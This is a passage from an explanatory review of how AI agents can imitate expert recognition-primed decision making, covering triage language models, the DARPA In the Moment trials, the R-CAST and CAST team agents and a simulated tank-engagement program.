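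Researchers can also present the same prepared problem to several people. In a study that Klein praises, pilots read a description of an aircraft fault and had to ask for any further information. Their questions showed which cues they used and in what order, so the researchers did not have to rely on the pilots' memory of a past event. However, a prepared problem contains only the factors its writers thought of, so it is less likely to reveal a cue that nobody had written down.

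### Recorded cases and trial and error

An agent can also learn from records of what people did. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe a system for medical triage, the sorting of casualties by who should get care first. The system uses the patient's clinical features and the decision-maker's priorities to look up earlier triage decisions, then adapts them to the new patient. Learning from records avoids having to get experts to explain their decisions. It also captures what they do when they are hurried or tired, which they may make sound more orderly in an interview.

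If the records leave out the outcome, the agent learns only what medics usually did. Even when they include it, they show only the result of the medic's choice, not the result of the alternative. If medics always treat a certain type of wound first and those patients do well, the records can't show whether the patients would have done equally well if they had waited. Such data may therefore give poor feedback even when the environment is regular.

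Trial and error supplies the missing results, because the agent can try the other option. Instance-based learning, a theory that Cleotilde Gonzalez, Javier Lerch and Christian Lebiere set out in 2003, describes how people improve at a changing task in this way. An agent that follows it stores each attempt as an instance, made up of the situation, the decision and how well it turned out. In a new situation it gives each possible action *a* a value:

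*V*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*i*) × *x*(*i*)

Here *x*(*i*) is the result of an earlier attempt *i* at that action, and *p*(*i*) is the probability that the agent recalls that attempt. These probabilities add up to 1 for each action. The agent is more likely to recall an attempt if it resembles the present situation or happened recently or often. The agent starts with rules of thumb or preset values, and relies on them less as its own results accumulate.

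In the usual version of the theory, the strength of a memory is inversely proportional to the square root of its age. The memory of a near-disaster from 10,000 hours ago is a tenth as strong as that of a routine success from 100 hours ago, if both resemble the present situation equally. The theory is meant to describe people, who forget in roughly this way, but a developer who wants an agent to help in emergencies may prefer to turn off the forgetting.

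No fire service would let an agent learn by making mistakes at real fires, so the agent has to practise in a simulator. There it can work through thousands of fires and get an immediate result each time, which satisfies both conditions for trustworthy intuition. But it learns the simulator's regularities. If the simulated floors never collapse, the agent will learn that a crew can safely stay in a hot, quiet room.

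### Language models as a source of recognition

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a huge body of writing that includes textbooks, case reports and accounts of accidents. Its experience is implicit in the parameters this training produces. Developers therefore don't have to write a record for each kind of situation, but operators have no separate record they can open and correct for a given situation, such as a basement fire.

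Little published work gives a language model an RPD structure. Some researchers have based the wording of prompts on Klein's model when asking whether a person should seek medical care, but patients are usually under much less time stress than a fire commander.

An agent for firefighter training comes closer in its setting. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner*, test it on a scene with a burning car, a man inside it and a fire extinguisher nearby. The program lists the possible goals, a general language model picks one, and a conventional planning program works out the steps. When the agent perceives something new, the model reconsiders the goal. The design has no expectancies or library of past fires. Its developers wanted characters that behave believably in front of trainees, and they accept that the characters' decisions may not be the best.

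The evidence is better on whether language models recognise medical emergencies. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) describes an automated search for better versions of a triage program. On short written cases, the best starting version caught 60 percent of the emergencies, and the best version from the search caught 97 percent. The improved version also correctly identified 83 percent of the non-emergencies and 81 percent of the cases that needed only self-care. It did not rely on the triage reference material, so the model seems to have had the knowledge already, and better instructions seem to have drawn it out, much as the interviewer's questions did with the nurses.

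Tidy written cases are easier than real ones, and the researchers regard the result as a specialised success that doesn't show how robust such a program is. On a second set of cases, from hospital records, the most accurate program did consult a triage reference and combined it with a structured vote.

After recognising an emergency, an agent must also choose what to do about it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) examined a triage tool already in use and found that its unsafe default behaviour came largely from its decision policy, the rule that turns an assessment into an action. Nobody had specified, for example, how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send a healthy person to hospital. An expert's record contains such a judgment implicitly, because the course of action reflects what that expert thought worth risking. A developer who uses a language model for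 recognition has to supply the judgment separately or accept the model's default.

### In the Moment

The largest effort to supply it is In the Moment, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. In its plans, DARPA (2023) listed attributes that an algorithm might share with a trusted person, including how it evaluates a situation, uses knowledge of the field and responds to time pressure, and the values it uses to prioritise care. The trials have mostly dealt with values.

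*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) supplied an early set of triage problems, with instructions for each attribute. A model told to show "low protocol focus" may break a rule that seems not to have been meant for the case. *ALIGN* (2025), a later system, illustrates the effect of such instructions with an injured thief and an injured person who had tried to stop him. The thief's injuries are worse, and the unadjusted model treats him first. When the only change is an instruction to give weight to what people morally deserve, the model treats the other person first.

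The systems that make these choices compare options, which Klein's fire commanders rarely did. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a version in which the language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and the system then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target person's profile. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to classical decision theory. Its language model lists the attributes that matter, weights them, drops the trivial ones and adds up a score for every action.

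Chen and colleagues tested this on 200 triage problems, each with a high or low target for an attribute such as fairness. GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, matched the target 55 percent of the time when it answered directly and 79 percent with the scoring method. When answering directly, it matched 88 percent of the high targets but only 22 percent of the low ones, so it mostly made the same kind of choice whatever the target was. Scoring raised the match rate for low targets to 68 percent. These percentages measure agreement with a set of priorities, not whether the triage was medically correct.

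Cohn and colleagues asked whether people would trust a system that shared their priorities. They built profiles of how much each person cared about saving the most lives and about the survivors' quality of life. They compared the spread of each person's choices with that of the system's, using a measure that is 0 when the two are identical. The participants didn't know whether a person or a machine had made the decisions they were rating.

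In a trial run with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, closer agreement did not predict trust for either attribute, saving lives or quality of life. After the researchers revised the scenarios, it predicted trust for saving lives only. It predicted trust for both only after they rescored the profiles from the same data with a new method. Because they chose that method after seeing the results, it needs a new trial. The profiles were also based on too few questions. The team estimated that a good profile needs 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but used about 12 per attribute in the trial run and six per scenario afterward.

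McVay, de Visser and colleagues report stronger results from 64 military medical staff in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The study used four attributes: how far a person favours patients who are not to blame for the situation, favours their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with those present. When forced to choose, participants preferred to delegate to the system that matched them over the unadjusted one 85 percent of the time. According to Kitware, the programme's second phase aimed to raise this figure from 60 to 85 percent. Matching was less strongly linked to trust ratings, with a correlation of about 0.23, which accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust.

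British medics took part in similar trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. They also learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), by Dstl, the UK defence laboratory that ran the trials, explains the design but gives no results.

These studies measure willingness to delegate, but a medic with bad priorities might well prefer a system that shares them. The designers chose problems with no single correct answer, so they could not score choices as right or wrong. In the revised trial, Cohn and colleagues also gave participants an injury severity score for each patient, so they had less to recognise for themselves. In the Moment has therefore shown that a language model can copy an expert's priorities, but it has not tested whether the model recognises a deteriorating patient as early as the nurses recognised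 an infection.

### What a language model gets feedback on

A language model's basic training gives it feedback on how well it predicts text. If it correctly predicts the next words of an accident report, training reinforces the prediction, whether or not the crew in the report made a good decision. Many reports include the outcome, so the model also gets some indirect feedback on decisions. But people write up disasters far more often than uneventful successes, and a report may leave out cues that the crew could see. Further training on tasks with checkable answers gives better feedback, but few emergencies have such answers.

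A model can also learn from results while it is being used. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave three laboratory tasks to five language models and to 360 people, 120 per task. In one, players drew cards from four decks, two of which paid well at first but lost money over time. All five models scored higher than the people, and four of them learned faster. In another, players could see the odds before betting. People bet more as the odds improved, whereas two of the models bet about 90 percent of what they had whatever the odds. High scores therefore don't show that a model decides as an experienced person would.

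The card task has fixed rules and gives a result after every draw, so it meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, argue that language models often falter in "wicked" environments, where conditions change and past lessons can mislead. They propose adding separate components for memory and learning. Their argument concerns design and does not establish how far newer models have the same weakness at a fire or in a field hospital.

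### Why rare emergencies are the hardest case

In 2013 a fire broke out at a fertiliser storage site in West, Texas. It looked to the crews like an ordinary building fire, for which their routines favoured a direct attack. The ammonium nitrate stored there detonated, killing several crew members. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, are inconsistent on how much the crews knew about the chemical, but attribute the decision to cues that fitted a familiar kind of fire.

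If one in every 1,000 apparent building fires hides an explosive hazard, a commander who has attended 500 such fires has a 61 percent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never having met one. A commander who hasn't might never mention the hazard in an interview, and an agent that learned from the same 500 fires would have only evidence in favour of going in. A test on 500 randomly chosen fires would probably contain no example either, so the agent could still get a perfect score.

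A good cue doesn't solve the problem. Say that a warning sign is present at 90 percent of the dangerous fires and 5 percent of the ordinary ones. When the agent detects it, the chance of an explosion rises from 0.1 percent to

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.8 percent

An ordinary fire is still far more likely. An agent that recommends the action for the most likely situation will recommend sending the crew in, and will nearly always be right. But if the building is empty, a commander might reasonably keep the crew out at a risk of 1.8 percent. To give that advice, the agent has to weigh what is at stake as well as recognize the situation.

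The same commander can be reliable about ordinary fires and unreliable about explosive ones. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Explosions may follow regular physical laws, but they are so rare that nobody sees enough of them to learn the warning signs. Feedback is also lopsided, because a commander who withdraws and sees no explosion can't tell whether the caution was necessary.

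Language models have an advantage here because their training text covers more than one commander's career. An ammonium nitrate explosion destroyed much of Oppau, Germany, in 1921, and people have written about such explosions ever since. A model told what is in the building could warn of the danger, but one given only a description of flames and smoke has the same misleading cues as the crew. Kern and colleagues also point to newer hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries, with which responders may have little experience. For the newest of these, there may be few experts to interview, few cases to record and little text for training a language model.

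## How the agent tests an action and notices that it misread the situation

At the fertiliser site in West, Texas, the cues fitted an ordinary building fire, so an agent that only matched cues to stored experience would probably have recommended the usual direct attack. After recognition, an agent can still catch a mistake by testing the plan before anyone carries it out, and by watching whether events unfold as the stored experience predicts.

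### Testing a plan by logic

R-CAST stores each plan with its preconditions, its effects, the conditions for ending it and its steps. In the design that Fan and colleagues published in 2005, the agent checks its knowledge base to see whether the preconditions can hold. It then adds the plan's effects to the knowledge base, as if the team had already acted, and works out whether the goals become true. If they do, the agent coordinates the plan with its teammates. If the plan fails either check, the agent returns to recognition.

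For example, the agent may plan to protect the airport from an approaching enemy unit (some details here are invented). The plan requires a free tank and a target that someone has identified as an enemy, and its effect is to remove the enemy unit. The agent also has a rule that the airport is safe when no enemy is heading for it. To test the plan, the agent confirms both preconditions, assumes that the enemy is gone and concludes that the airport is safe, so the plan passes. The agent then has to withdraw the assumption, or it would ignore an enemy that is still on its way.

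This test takes a few look-ups and inferences, so it suits an agent with only seconds to act. It screens out plans that cannot start and plans that would not serve the goal. But the agent assumes that the listed effects will occur. In this example, it does not check whether the tank will reach the enemy before the enemy reaches the airport.

The commander on the highway overpass, by contrast, rejected the standard harness because he pictured the danger of turning the woman over. An R-CAST plan for the same rescue might list a harness and a trained rescuer as preconditions and a secured victim as its effect, and it would pass the agent's check. The agent could reject the plan only if whoever wrote it had foreseen the problem and added a precondition that the crew can turn the victim over safely. ShadowBox Training explains that experts simulate an action partly to make sure they are not forgetting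 anything. The agent's check can't do this because it covers only what is written in the plan.

An expert who finds a flaw in a plan may repair the plan instead of dropping it. In the R-CAST patent, *Agent-Based Collaborative Recognition-Primed Decision-Making* (Yen, Fan and colleagues, 2013), the human user makes such repairs and can do so while the agent is evaluating the plan.

### Simulating what would happen

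Some agents that play commanders in military simulations do more of the mental simulation themselves. RPD-Soar, which runs on a general architecture for modelling human thought called Soar, simulates the courses of action that might apply, so it can handle a new situation with knowledge it already has. Soar can then store the result as a new rule, a process known as chunking, so the agent can recognise the answer next time without simulating again. In tests on typical tactical scenarios, RPD-Soar sometimes chose a reasonable action that was not the best one. Its developers wanted this because human commanders do the same. Laird, Xu and Wintermute describe a wider set of methods for Soar agents, which can predict an action's consequences from rules, remembered episodes, general knowledge or mental imagery, or by breaking the task into parts.

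*Event Prediction for Modeling Mental Simulation in Naturalistic Decision Making* (Kunde and Darken, 2005) shows why prediction matters with an example in which a platoon is defending a position when one enemy tank comes round a hillside. A typical simulated commander concludes that there is only one tank and fires. A human commander expects more tanks to follow and would probably wait, because early shots would warn the others, which might then take cover, call for artillery or try to outflank the platoon.

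In their next paper, Kunde and Darken (2006), in *A Mental Simulation-Based Decision-Making Architecture Applied to Ground Combat*, built a program at the US Naval Postgraduate School that chooses between firing and waiting. It starts by forecasting how many enemy tanks will be visible at the next observation. For this it uses a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. If *n*(*i*, *j*) is the number of times that *j* visible tanks have followed *i* visible tanks, the probability of going from *i* to *j* is

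*P*(*i* → *j*) = *n*(*i*, *j*) / Σ *n*(*i*, *k*)

where the sum runs over every number *k* that has followed *i*. The program draws its forecast at random using these probabilities, so it sometimes predicts an unlikely event. It also estimates how long the change will take, usually from the median of past cases.

The program then has to predict whether the tanks will stay in view. The combat simulator reported tanks that observers detected but not tanks that disappeared from sight, so Kunde and Darken estimated this from the terrain. They divided the terrain into squares 100 metres across, placed about four to six stationary tanks in each, and ran the simulator 50 times. A square counted as good if the observers detected at least half of its tanks in 90 percent of the runs. Finally, the program looks up the losses on both sides in earlier runs where the platoon fired at once and in those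 where it waited.

If the enemy is already dangerously close, the program fires. Otherwise it combines the forecasts like this:

| Forecast of visible tanks | Share of enemy platoon now in view | Terrain ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Over 75% | Any | Fire |
| More | 75% or less | Good | Hold fire |
| More | 75% or less | Bad | Hold fire only if past losses favour waiting |
| Same or fewer | Over 50% | Any | Fire |
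| Same or fewer | 50% or less | Good | Hold fire only if past losses favour waiting |
| Same or fewer | 50% or less | Bad | Fire |

When the first of four tanks comes round the hillside, the program usually waits if it expects more tanks and the ground ahead is open. It fires once three are in view and it expects no others.

Kunde and Darken compared the program with officers who watched the simulation and predicted how many tanks would be visible next. In one experiment, the officers got 58 percent of their first predictions right without help and 79 percent right when they could see the statistics that the program used. The program scored 75 percent in both conditions. Each condition had only four runs, and the officers always worked without help first, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

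The program also fired at about the same time as the officers, within one standard deviation of their average in every run except the first. Kunde and Darken attribute that exception partly to army officers who applied map-reading knowledge that the simulator did not include. On real ground, that knowledge might have given the officers an advantage over a program that had learned only from the simulator.

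### Restarting or refining a decision

A plan can pass any of these tests and still be wrong for the situation. If the agent has misread a fire, it will test the plan against goals that belong to a different kind of fire. It can discover the mistake by monitoring its expectancies. R-CAST starts doing this as soon as it has recognised the situation, while it is still testing the plan, and continues until the plan is complete.

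The algorithm that Fan and colleagues published in 2005 works as a loop:

1. Choose the decision space for the task, find the best-matching experience in it, and tell the team.
2. Check the expectancies of that experience, and sort any broken ones into crucial and minor.
3. If time has run out, go on to the next task.
4. Otherwise, update the picture of the situation. If a crucial expectancy has broken, search the whole decision space again. If only minor ones have broken, consider just the additional cues connected with them and refine the current choice.
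5. Tell the team about any new choice, and return to step 2.

At the laundry-chute fire, the crucial expectancy would be that the crews could get above the fire in time. When the crews reported that the fire had already passed them, the agent would search all its experiences of building fires and might find one that called for evacuation. A minor expectancy might be that the second-floor corridor would stay clear of smoke. If smoke appeared there, the agent would keep the plan to fight the fire from above and look for a more detailed version that included a hose for that corridor.

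Whoever writes the experience therefore has to label each expectancy correctly. Fan and colleagues found that a refined experience usually kept the same goals as the one it replaced. So if someone had labelled the expectancy that crews would get above the fire as minor, the agent would probably keep trying to put the fire out when it should be getting people out of the building. Fan and colleagues consider the distinction between crucial and minor expectancies important, but they do not explain how to draw it.

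The loop helps under time stress because each pass begins with a decision already made. The agent therefore has something to act on whenever time runs out, and a longer deadline allows more improvements. Fan and colleagues say this "virtually guarantees" that the agent will not miss a critical decision, but the guarantee begins only after the first recognition, and the decision may still be wrong. The published steps also have a gap, because the agent checks the clock after it finds a broken expectancy but before it responds. If a crucial expectancy breaks on the last pass, the agent moves on and leaves the wrong decision in place.

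### Backing up one level

A full search takes time, and the agent may need it just when the situation is changing fastest. Fan and colleagues (2009) reduce the need for full searches by arranging experiences in trees. The most general experience is at the root, and each level below adds cues and expectancies. The agent starts at the root and moves down as it learns more. It uses recognition anchors to mark the experiences that seem closest to the current situation. When something unexpected happens, it can go back up one level from an anchor and look for a better branch.

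Backing up one level at a time could require far fewer comparisons than searching the whole tree. Suppose a tree has four levels below the root, and each experience above the bottom level has four more detailed versions. The tree contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 experiences. An agent that backs up one level from the bottom has only three alternatives to compare at the level it left, while a full search could involve all 341.

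However, the three alternatives share every assumption in the experience above them. For example, an agent might have classified a fire as a basement fire spreading upwards, then as one in a laundry chute. If the chute turns out to be clear, the agent might back up one level and consider a lift shaft or a stairwell. If the fire began in the attic, none of these would fit, and the agent would have to back up further or start again.

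The agent can place anchors on several branches at once to consider more than one interpretation of the situation. It can also save its anchors to deal with something else, such as a roadside bomb, and restore them when it returns. An earlier design by Fan and colleagues allows one detailed experience to refine two general ones, so an agent backing up from the detailed one would have two routes to consider.

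### Two crowds that move apart

One experience in the 2009 paper concerns two crowds in a city. Its cue is that the crowds are close together, and its expectancy is that they will move closer. Its goal is peacekeeping, and its action is to raise an alert about a merging threat. The experience also includes the event that would contradict it, the crowds moving away from each other.

Suppose that the agent counts crowds as close when they are less than 500 metres apart, and receives a report every 15 seconds. The distances here are invented:

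| Time | Distance between crowds | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 450 metres | Matches the experience and begins monitoring |
| 15 seconds | 400 metres | Confirms the expectancy and raises the alert |
| 30 seconds | 470 metres | Detects the contradiction and ends the alert process |

At 30 seconds, the crowds are still close enough to satisfy the cue, so an agent that checked only cues would match the same experience again. The agent needs to check the expectancy to detect that the threat is receding.

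Crowds that stop 400 metres apart are harder to interpret. They are not moving closer as expected, but they are not moving away either. The record sets no deadline for them to merge, so the agent could wait indefinitely. A more useful expectancy would be that the crowds will be less than 300 metres apart within two minutes, because the agent could clearly tell if it had failed.

A developer then has to choose the deadline, and might use the median time that past crowds took to merge, much as Kunde and Darken estimate when the next tank will appear. But half of the crowds that do merge take longer than the median, and the agent would wrongly abandon its reading of them. If the developer allowed enough time for 95 percent of past mergers, the agent would make this error in only 5 percent of mergers, but it would take longer to notice that it had misread the situation.

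The agent also can't tell from a broken expectancy why events didn't go as expected. If soldiers responded to the alert and separated the crowds, the agent would see the same movement as if the crowds had never meant to merge. It would be right to end the alert in both cases, but it would have misread the situation only in the second. An agent that learns from its results would need to know what the soldiers did.

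Fan and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which two crowds should stay in separate areas but begin to merge. The agent detects this and decides to adapt its plan. Its human partner can see which stage of the decision process the agent has reached, and can override the agent by choosing to gather more information and restart recognition.

### When no stored experience fits

If a new search also fails to find a suitable experience, the agent has to build a story. The patent by Yen and colleagues describes how a team of agents could test one. Each agent assumes that a proposed explanation is true and works out what should already have happened, what should be happening now, what should happen next, and what else must be true. The team checks these predictions and counts each failure as evidence against the explanation. Here the patent does use deadlines. In one example, an event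 should happen within a minute but does not. The cruiser captain who held his fire in 1988 tested the idea of an attack in a similar way.

The agents can organise this kind of test, but they depend on someone to suggest good explanations. In the part of the patent that describes R-CAST itself, the agent shows the unfamiliar situation to its human user, who can propose assumptions, connect pieces of information or name expectancies to check. The agent then gathers evidence from its teammates. If the resulting plan works, the agent stores the case as a new experience.

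However, one success is weak evidence that a method works. The woman on the overpass survived, but she slipped through the ladder belt. An agent that recorded only her survival would store the belt as a workable rescue method.

### The test with 48 joint tasks

Fan and colleagues tested whether R-CAST would change its plan in a simulated defence of an airport and a supply route. The agent controlled a tank and had one human partner. Two other people acted as the intelligence officer, who identified approaching units, and the logistics officer, who delivered supplies. The scenario had 48 joint tasks, each with two units that could be enemy or neutral. A new pair appeared after the team had dealt with the previous one.

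Most of the pairs changed direction partway through. In the pattern labelled V, both units headed for the airport. Pattern K began the same way, but one unit then moved away. An agent could not have told these patterns apart at the start, however good its matching, so it had to monitor the units as they moved.

The human partner only had to click the button for the pattern the units were following. In one case, both units approached the airport and the partner clicked V. The intelligence officer identified one of them as an enemy, and the agent sent the tank to an attack point. While the tank was on its way, the enemy turned back. The partner clicked K, and the agent called off the attack.

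The agent dropped its plan and made a new decision whenever the partner reported a change soon enough. This shows that the software responds correctly when one of its facts changes, but not that the agent can notice such a change itself, because the partner detected the changes. Fan and colleagues do not say how many reports were late or missed, and they did not run the same tasks with an agent that lacked expectancy monitoring.

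They also gave people this job in a later experiment because they judged that humans are generally better at spatial reasoning than agents. That was a judgement about the software of 2005. The simplest part of the job does not need a person, since a program given the enemy's position could check whether the enemy was moving away from the airport. It is harder to decide whether a unit that turns aside is retreating or taking another route.

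### Late reports and missing forecasts

An agent that receives its own reports can still rely on outdated information. In the 2009 study, field reports arrived every 5, 10 or 15 seconds. In one published script, a crowd can move at 0.8 distance units per second, so it could travel 12 units between reports 15 seconds apart. If the crowd turned round just after a report, the agent would keep treating its expectancy as confirmed until the next one. Its advice could be wrong during that time, and operators who relied on it could repeat the error.

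R-CAST did not estimate what had happened since the last report or what would happen next. Fan and colleagues give the example of a friendly unit that is the closest to the target and will be free in one second. The agent would overlook it and recommend a unit further away. It could also fail to warn that a target was approaching a school or hospital. They say that developers could add forecasting, but that agents will always fail in some way, so the operator has to correct them. The related study *NDM-Based Cognitive Agents for Supporting Decision-Making Teams* also concludes that people are better at projecting how a situation will develop, and agents are better at seeking and filtering information.

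A basic forecast needs only the last known position *x*, the velocity *v* and the time *t* since the report:

*x*(now) = *x* + *v* × *t*

Kunde and Darken's program makes a similar estimate from each tank's speed and direction. Such an estimate would correct for much of the delay if a crowd kept walking the same way, but if an enemy had just turned back from the airport, it would be further from the enemy's true position than the last report was.

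## How the agent works out what information its teammates need

An agent with late or incomplete reports can often get the missing fact from a teammate if one of them realises it matters. The patent by Yen and colleagues gives a fictional example of how this can fail. An intelligence agency learns that a terrorist who knows how to use lethal chemicals is at large. A factory tells the police that it has lost a truckload of phosgene, which is used to make plastics. The police don't know that phosgene can also serve as a chemical weapon, so they open a routine theft case, and neither office has a reason to tell the other what it knows.

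An agent that supports a team has to work out which facts matter to which teammate, because if teammates shared everything, each would have to read it all. If ten offices each sent 30 reports an hour to the other nine, every office would receive 270 an hour, or one about every 13 seconds.

### What messages cost a team

Researchers who study human teams distinguish explicit coordination, in which people respond to requests, from implicit coordination, in which they anticipate what others need and supply it unasked. Asking requires an extra message and a wait for the reply. In a review of earlier studies, Butchibabu and three co-authors (2016) report that when teams rely mainly on anticipation, those under time pressure work faster and those with heavy workloads make fewer errors.

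A common measure is the anticipation ratio, the total number of messages divided by the number of requests. A team that sends 60 messages, 20 of them requests, has a ratio of 3. The review treats any value above 1 as a sign that people offer more information than they ask for, but a team that only asks and answers questions would score 2 by this definition.

In their own experiment, Butchibabu and colleagues had 13 teams of four people steer simulated robots through nine rooms to collect coloured blocks. The players could not see one another or talk, and communicated by choosing messages from a menu. On the hardest task, which was to deliver six blocks in a mixed order of colours, the five best teams sent more messages about their next goal, relative to status updates, than the five worst teams did (*p* = 0.039). This does not prove that announcing goals made them faster, since a team that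 works well may simply have clearer plans to announce.

Overload may also matter less than designers fear. In *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance*, Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues (1998) found that good coordination predicted the success of management teams but overload did not. This may not apply to a crew tracking approaching aircraft, which can't catch up on messages later as managers often can.

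### From a cue to a fact that someone can obtain

R-CAST derives its information needs from the cues and expectancies of the experiences it is considering. In the patent, an agent that has settled on one experience in a tree looks for the cues of the more detailed experiences below it, and watches the expectancies of the current experience and the more general experiences above it. In the earlier example of a tree of 341 experiences, an agent two levels below the root would need the cues of four experiences and the expectancies of three, and could ignore the other 334 for now.

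Often nobody can look up a cue directly. Suppose the cue is that a hostile crowd is threatening a hospital. The agent uses inference rules to break this down into facts that someone can obtain:

| Part of the cue | Facts it depends on | Where to get them |
|---|---|---|
| The crowd is near the hospital | Positions of the crowd and the hospital | Field reports, map |
| The crowd is hostile | Which activists are in it, and whose side they are on | Field reports, intelligence database |

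Fan and colleagues' agent works down from the cue through a set of rules to find what information is missing, then works back up through the same rules to combine the facts when they arrive. If the only missing fact is one activist's allegiance, the agent can request that instead of everything about the crowd.

When the agent asks for help, it sends the cue and the tree of facts beneath it, and marks the facts it lacks. A teammate who cannot judge whether the crowd is a threat may still know the activist. In the design by Fan and colleagues, a teammate can also reply with a different tree, perhaps one in which weapons indicate hostility, which the first agent can then learn. Agents could spread bad rules this way as easily as good ones. A human partner can revise the trees, which changes what the agents ask for and pass on.

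Whether an agent offers information or has to be asked for it depends on whether it has experiences similar to those of the teammate making the decision. Suppose an operations agent announces that it is deciding what to do about two units approaching an airport. An intelligence agent with similar experiences knows that the decision depends on whether the units are hostile, so it offers this information unasked. A logistics agent without such experiences can't anticipate the need, so the operations agent has to ask it where the supply truck is. Once the operations agent has recognised the situation, it subscribes to updates on its expectancies, such as the units' pattern of movement. Fan and colleagues treat its announcement of what it has recognised as an implicit request for teammates to watch for changes in these expectancies.

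In the phosgene case, the police department's agent reports the theft to a group of chemical specialists, whose agent connects it with the missing terrorist. This works because someone has already recorded the specialists' interest in such materials. An agent has reason to offer a fact only if a stored experience, rule or request makes it relevant.

### A shared record of the decision

In psychology, a shared mental model is the overlapping understanding that team members have of their goals, roles and ways of working. In R-CAST it is a data structure with four parts: the team's procedures, its structure, its common knowledge of the field, and a graph of what each member needs to know at the current stage. Each agent keeps its own expertise and beliefs in a private model.

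The idea comes from CAST, an earlier architecture (Yen et al., 2001). CAST agents assume that every team member needs to know the others' progress. They infer further needs from the team's plan. For example, if the next step is to attack a target, they infer that whoever will attack it needs its position. They also treat any request for information as a need.

An agent's information needs change as a decision progresses. Once it has chosen a plan, it needs new cues less and information about its expectancies more. Fan and colleagues therefore let agents exchange their recognition anchors, the markers that show which experiences they are considering. An agent can send its anchors as a string of bits, with a 1 for each marked experience in its tree and a 0 for each of the others. For a tree of 341 experiences, the string takes about 43 bytes. The receiving agent must have the same tree in the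 same order, or it will assign the markers to the wrong experiences.

The operator can follow the agent's progress on a screen, but the agent learns much less about the operator, who may have privately concluded that a crowd is harmless or may not have looked at the screen for a minute. Unless the operator does something the software can record, the agent will keep anticipating needs the operator no longer has.

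### One report, step by step

In the 2009 study by Fan and colleagues, an agent took the role of intelligence officer and supplied a human operations officer, who decided where to send soldiers. Suppose it receives a report of a new crowd of 27 people that includes an activist it does not know. It handles the report in four steps:

1. It adds the crowd's position, size and activist to its picture of the situation.
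2. If the previous report was about something else, such as a roadside bomb, it switches to its tree of experiences about crowds.
3. It checks whether the news could affect which target the operations officer chooses or how many units to send. A new crowd could, so it sends an alert.
4. It checks what the officer still needs to know about the active targets. The activist's allegiance is missing, so it queries the intelligence database and passes on the answer.

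The number of soldiers the officer needs depends on the crowd's size and whether it contains an enemy activist. In the scenarios of Fan and colleagues, a crowd of 10 to 35 people counts as medium. One squad can monitor it if no activist is present, but the officer needs two squads to disperse it if one is. If the same crowd grows to 49, it counts as large and requires three squads.

An agent that applied the third step strictly would stay silent while the crowd grew from 27 to 30 and then 34, because the officer would still need two squads. But the officer might want to know about the growth to keep a third squad free. The written instructions for the intelligence role avoid this problem by requiring an alert whenever a crowd's size changes, which gives the officer more messages to read.

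The patent describes a version in which the agent assists a human intelligence officer. The agent receives a report of a crowd of 15 that includes a known person, queries the database and finds that this person is a high threat. It then displays an alert on the intelligence officer's map. It adds the alert to the shared map and notifies the operations officer only after the intelligence officer confirms it. This lets the intelligence officer stop a false alarm or add information, but it delays a genuine warning if he is busy.

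### When a message is worth sending

The CAST team also worked out a rule for weighing a message's benefit against its cost. Yen, Fan and colleagues, in *On Modeling and Simulating Agent Teamwork in CAST*, have the agent estimate the probability *p* that a teammate needs a fact and the probability *q* that the teammate doesn't already know it. The agent then compares two values:

*V*(send) = *U* − *W* × (1 − *pq*) − *K*

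*V*(stay silent) = −*L* × *pq*

Here *U* is the value of the information, *W* the penalty for a wasted message, *K* the cost of sending it and *L* the loss if a teammate needs the fact and does not get it. On a battlefield, *K* includes the risk that the enemy will overhear the message and locate the sender.

For example, a scout sees an enemy that any one of four fighters might have to attack, so *p* is 1/4 for each fighter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *U* is 10, *W* is 12, *K* is 3 and *L* is 20. If the chance that a particular fighter doesn't know about the enemy is 90 percent, sending scores −2.3 and silence −4.5, so the scout sends the message. If the chance is 50 percent, sending scores −3.5 and silence −2.5, so the scout stays silent.

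The formula counts the full value *U* even if the teammate already knows the fact or will never need it. If *W* were only 5, a message that was certain to be useless would score 10 − 5 − 3 = 2 and silence would score 0, so the agent would send the message. Whoever sets the numbers has to make the penalty for waste large enough to prevent this.

Yen and colleagues tested the rule in simulated battles between two teams of agents. Scouts could see but not shoot, fighters could shoot but not see, and at least four bombers had to surround the enemy base. The scouts always used the rule for messages to fighters. When they also used it for warnings to bombers, the team completed 42 of 250 missions, compared with 22 when the scouts always warned the nearest bomber. Holding back some warnings helped in a setting where the enemy could overhear them, although most missions failed under both methods.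 No people took part, so the test did not measure how interruptions affect human operators.

The burden of receiving information depends on how busy the person is. Fan and Yen (2007) argue in *Realistic Cognitive Load Modeling for Enhancing Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Collaboration* that there is no point in sending information to a teammate who is too overloaded to process it. Their agents estimate a partner's load from performance on a second task, measured by how many items of new information the person recalls correctly. The model has five levels of load and gives the probability of each score at each level. If all five levels were equally likely beforehand, a person who recalled four items would have a 78 percent chance of being heavily loaded and a 20 percent chance of being overloaded. The agent also considers earlier scores, so one poor result has less influence.

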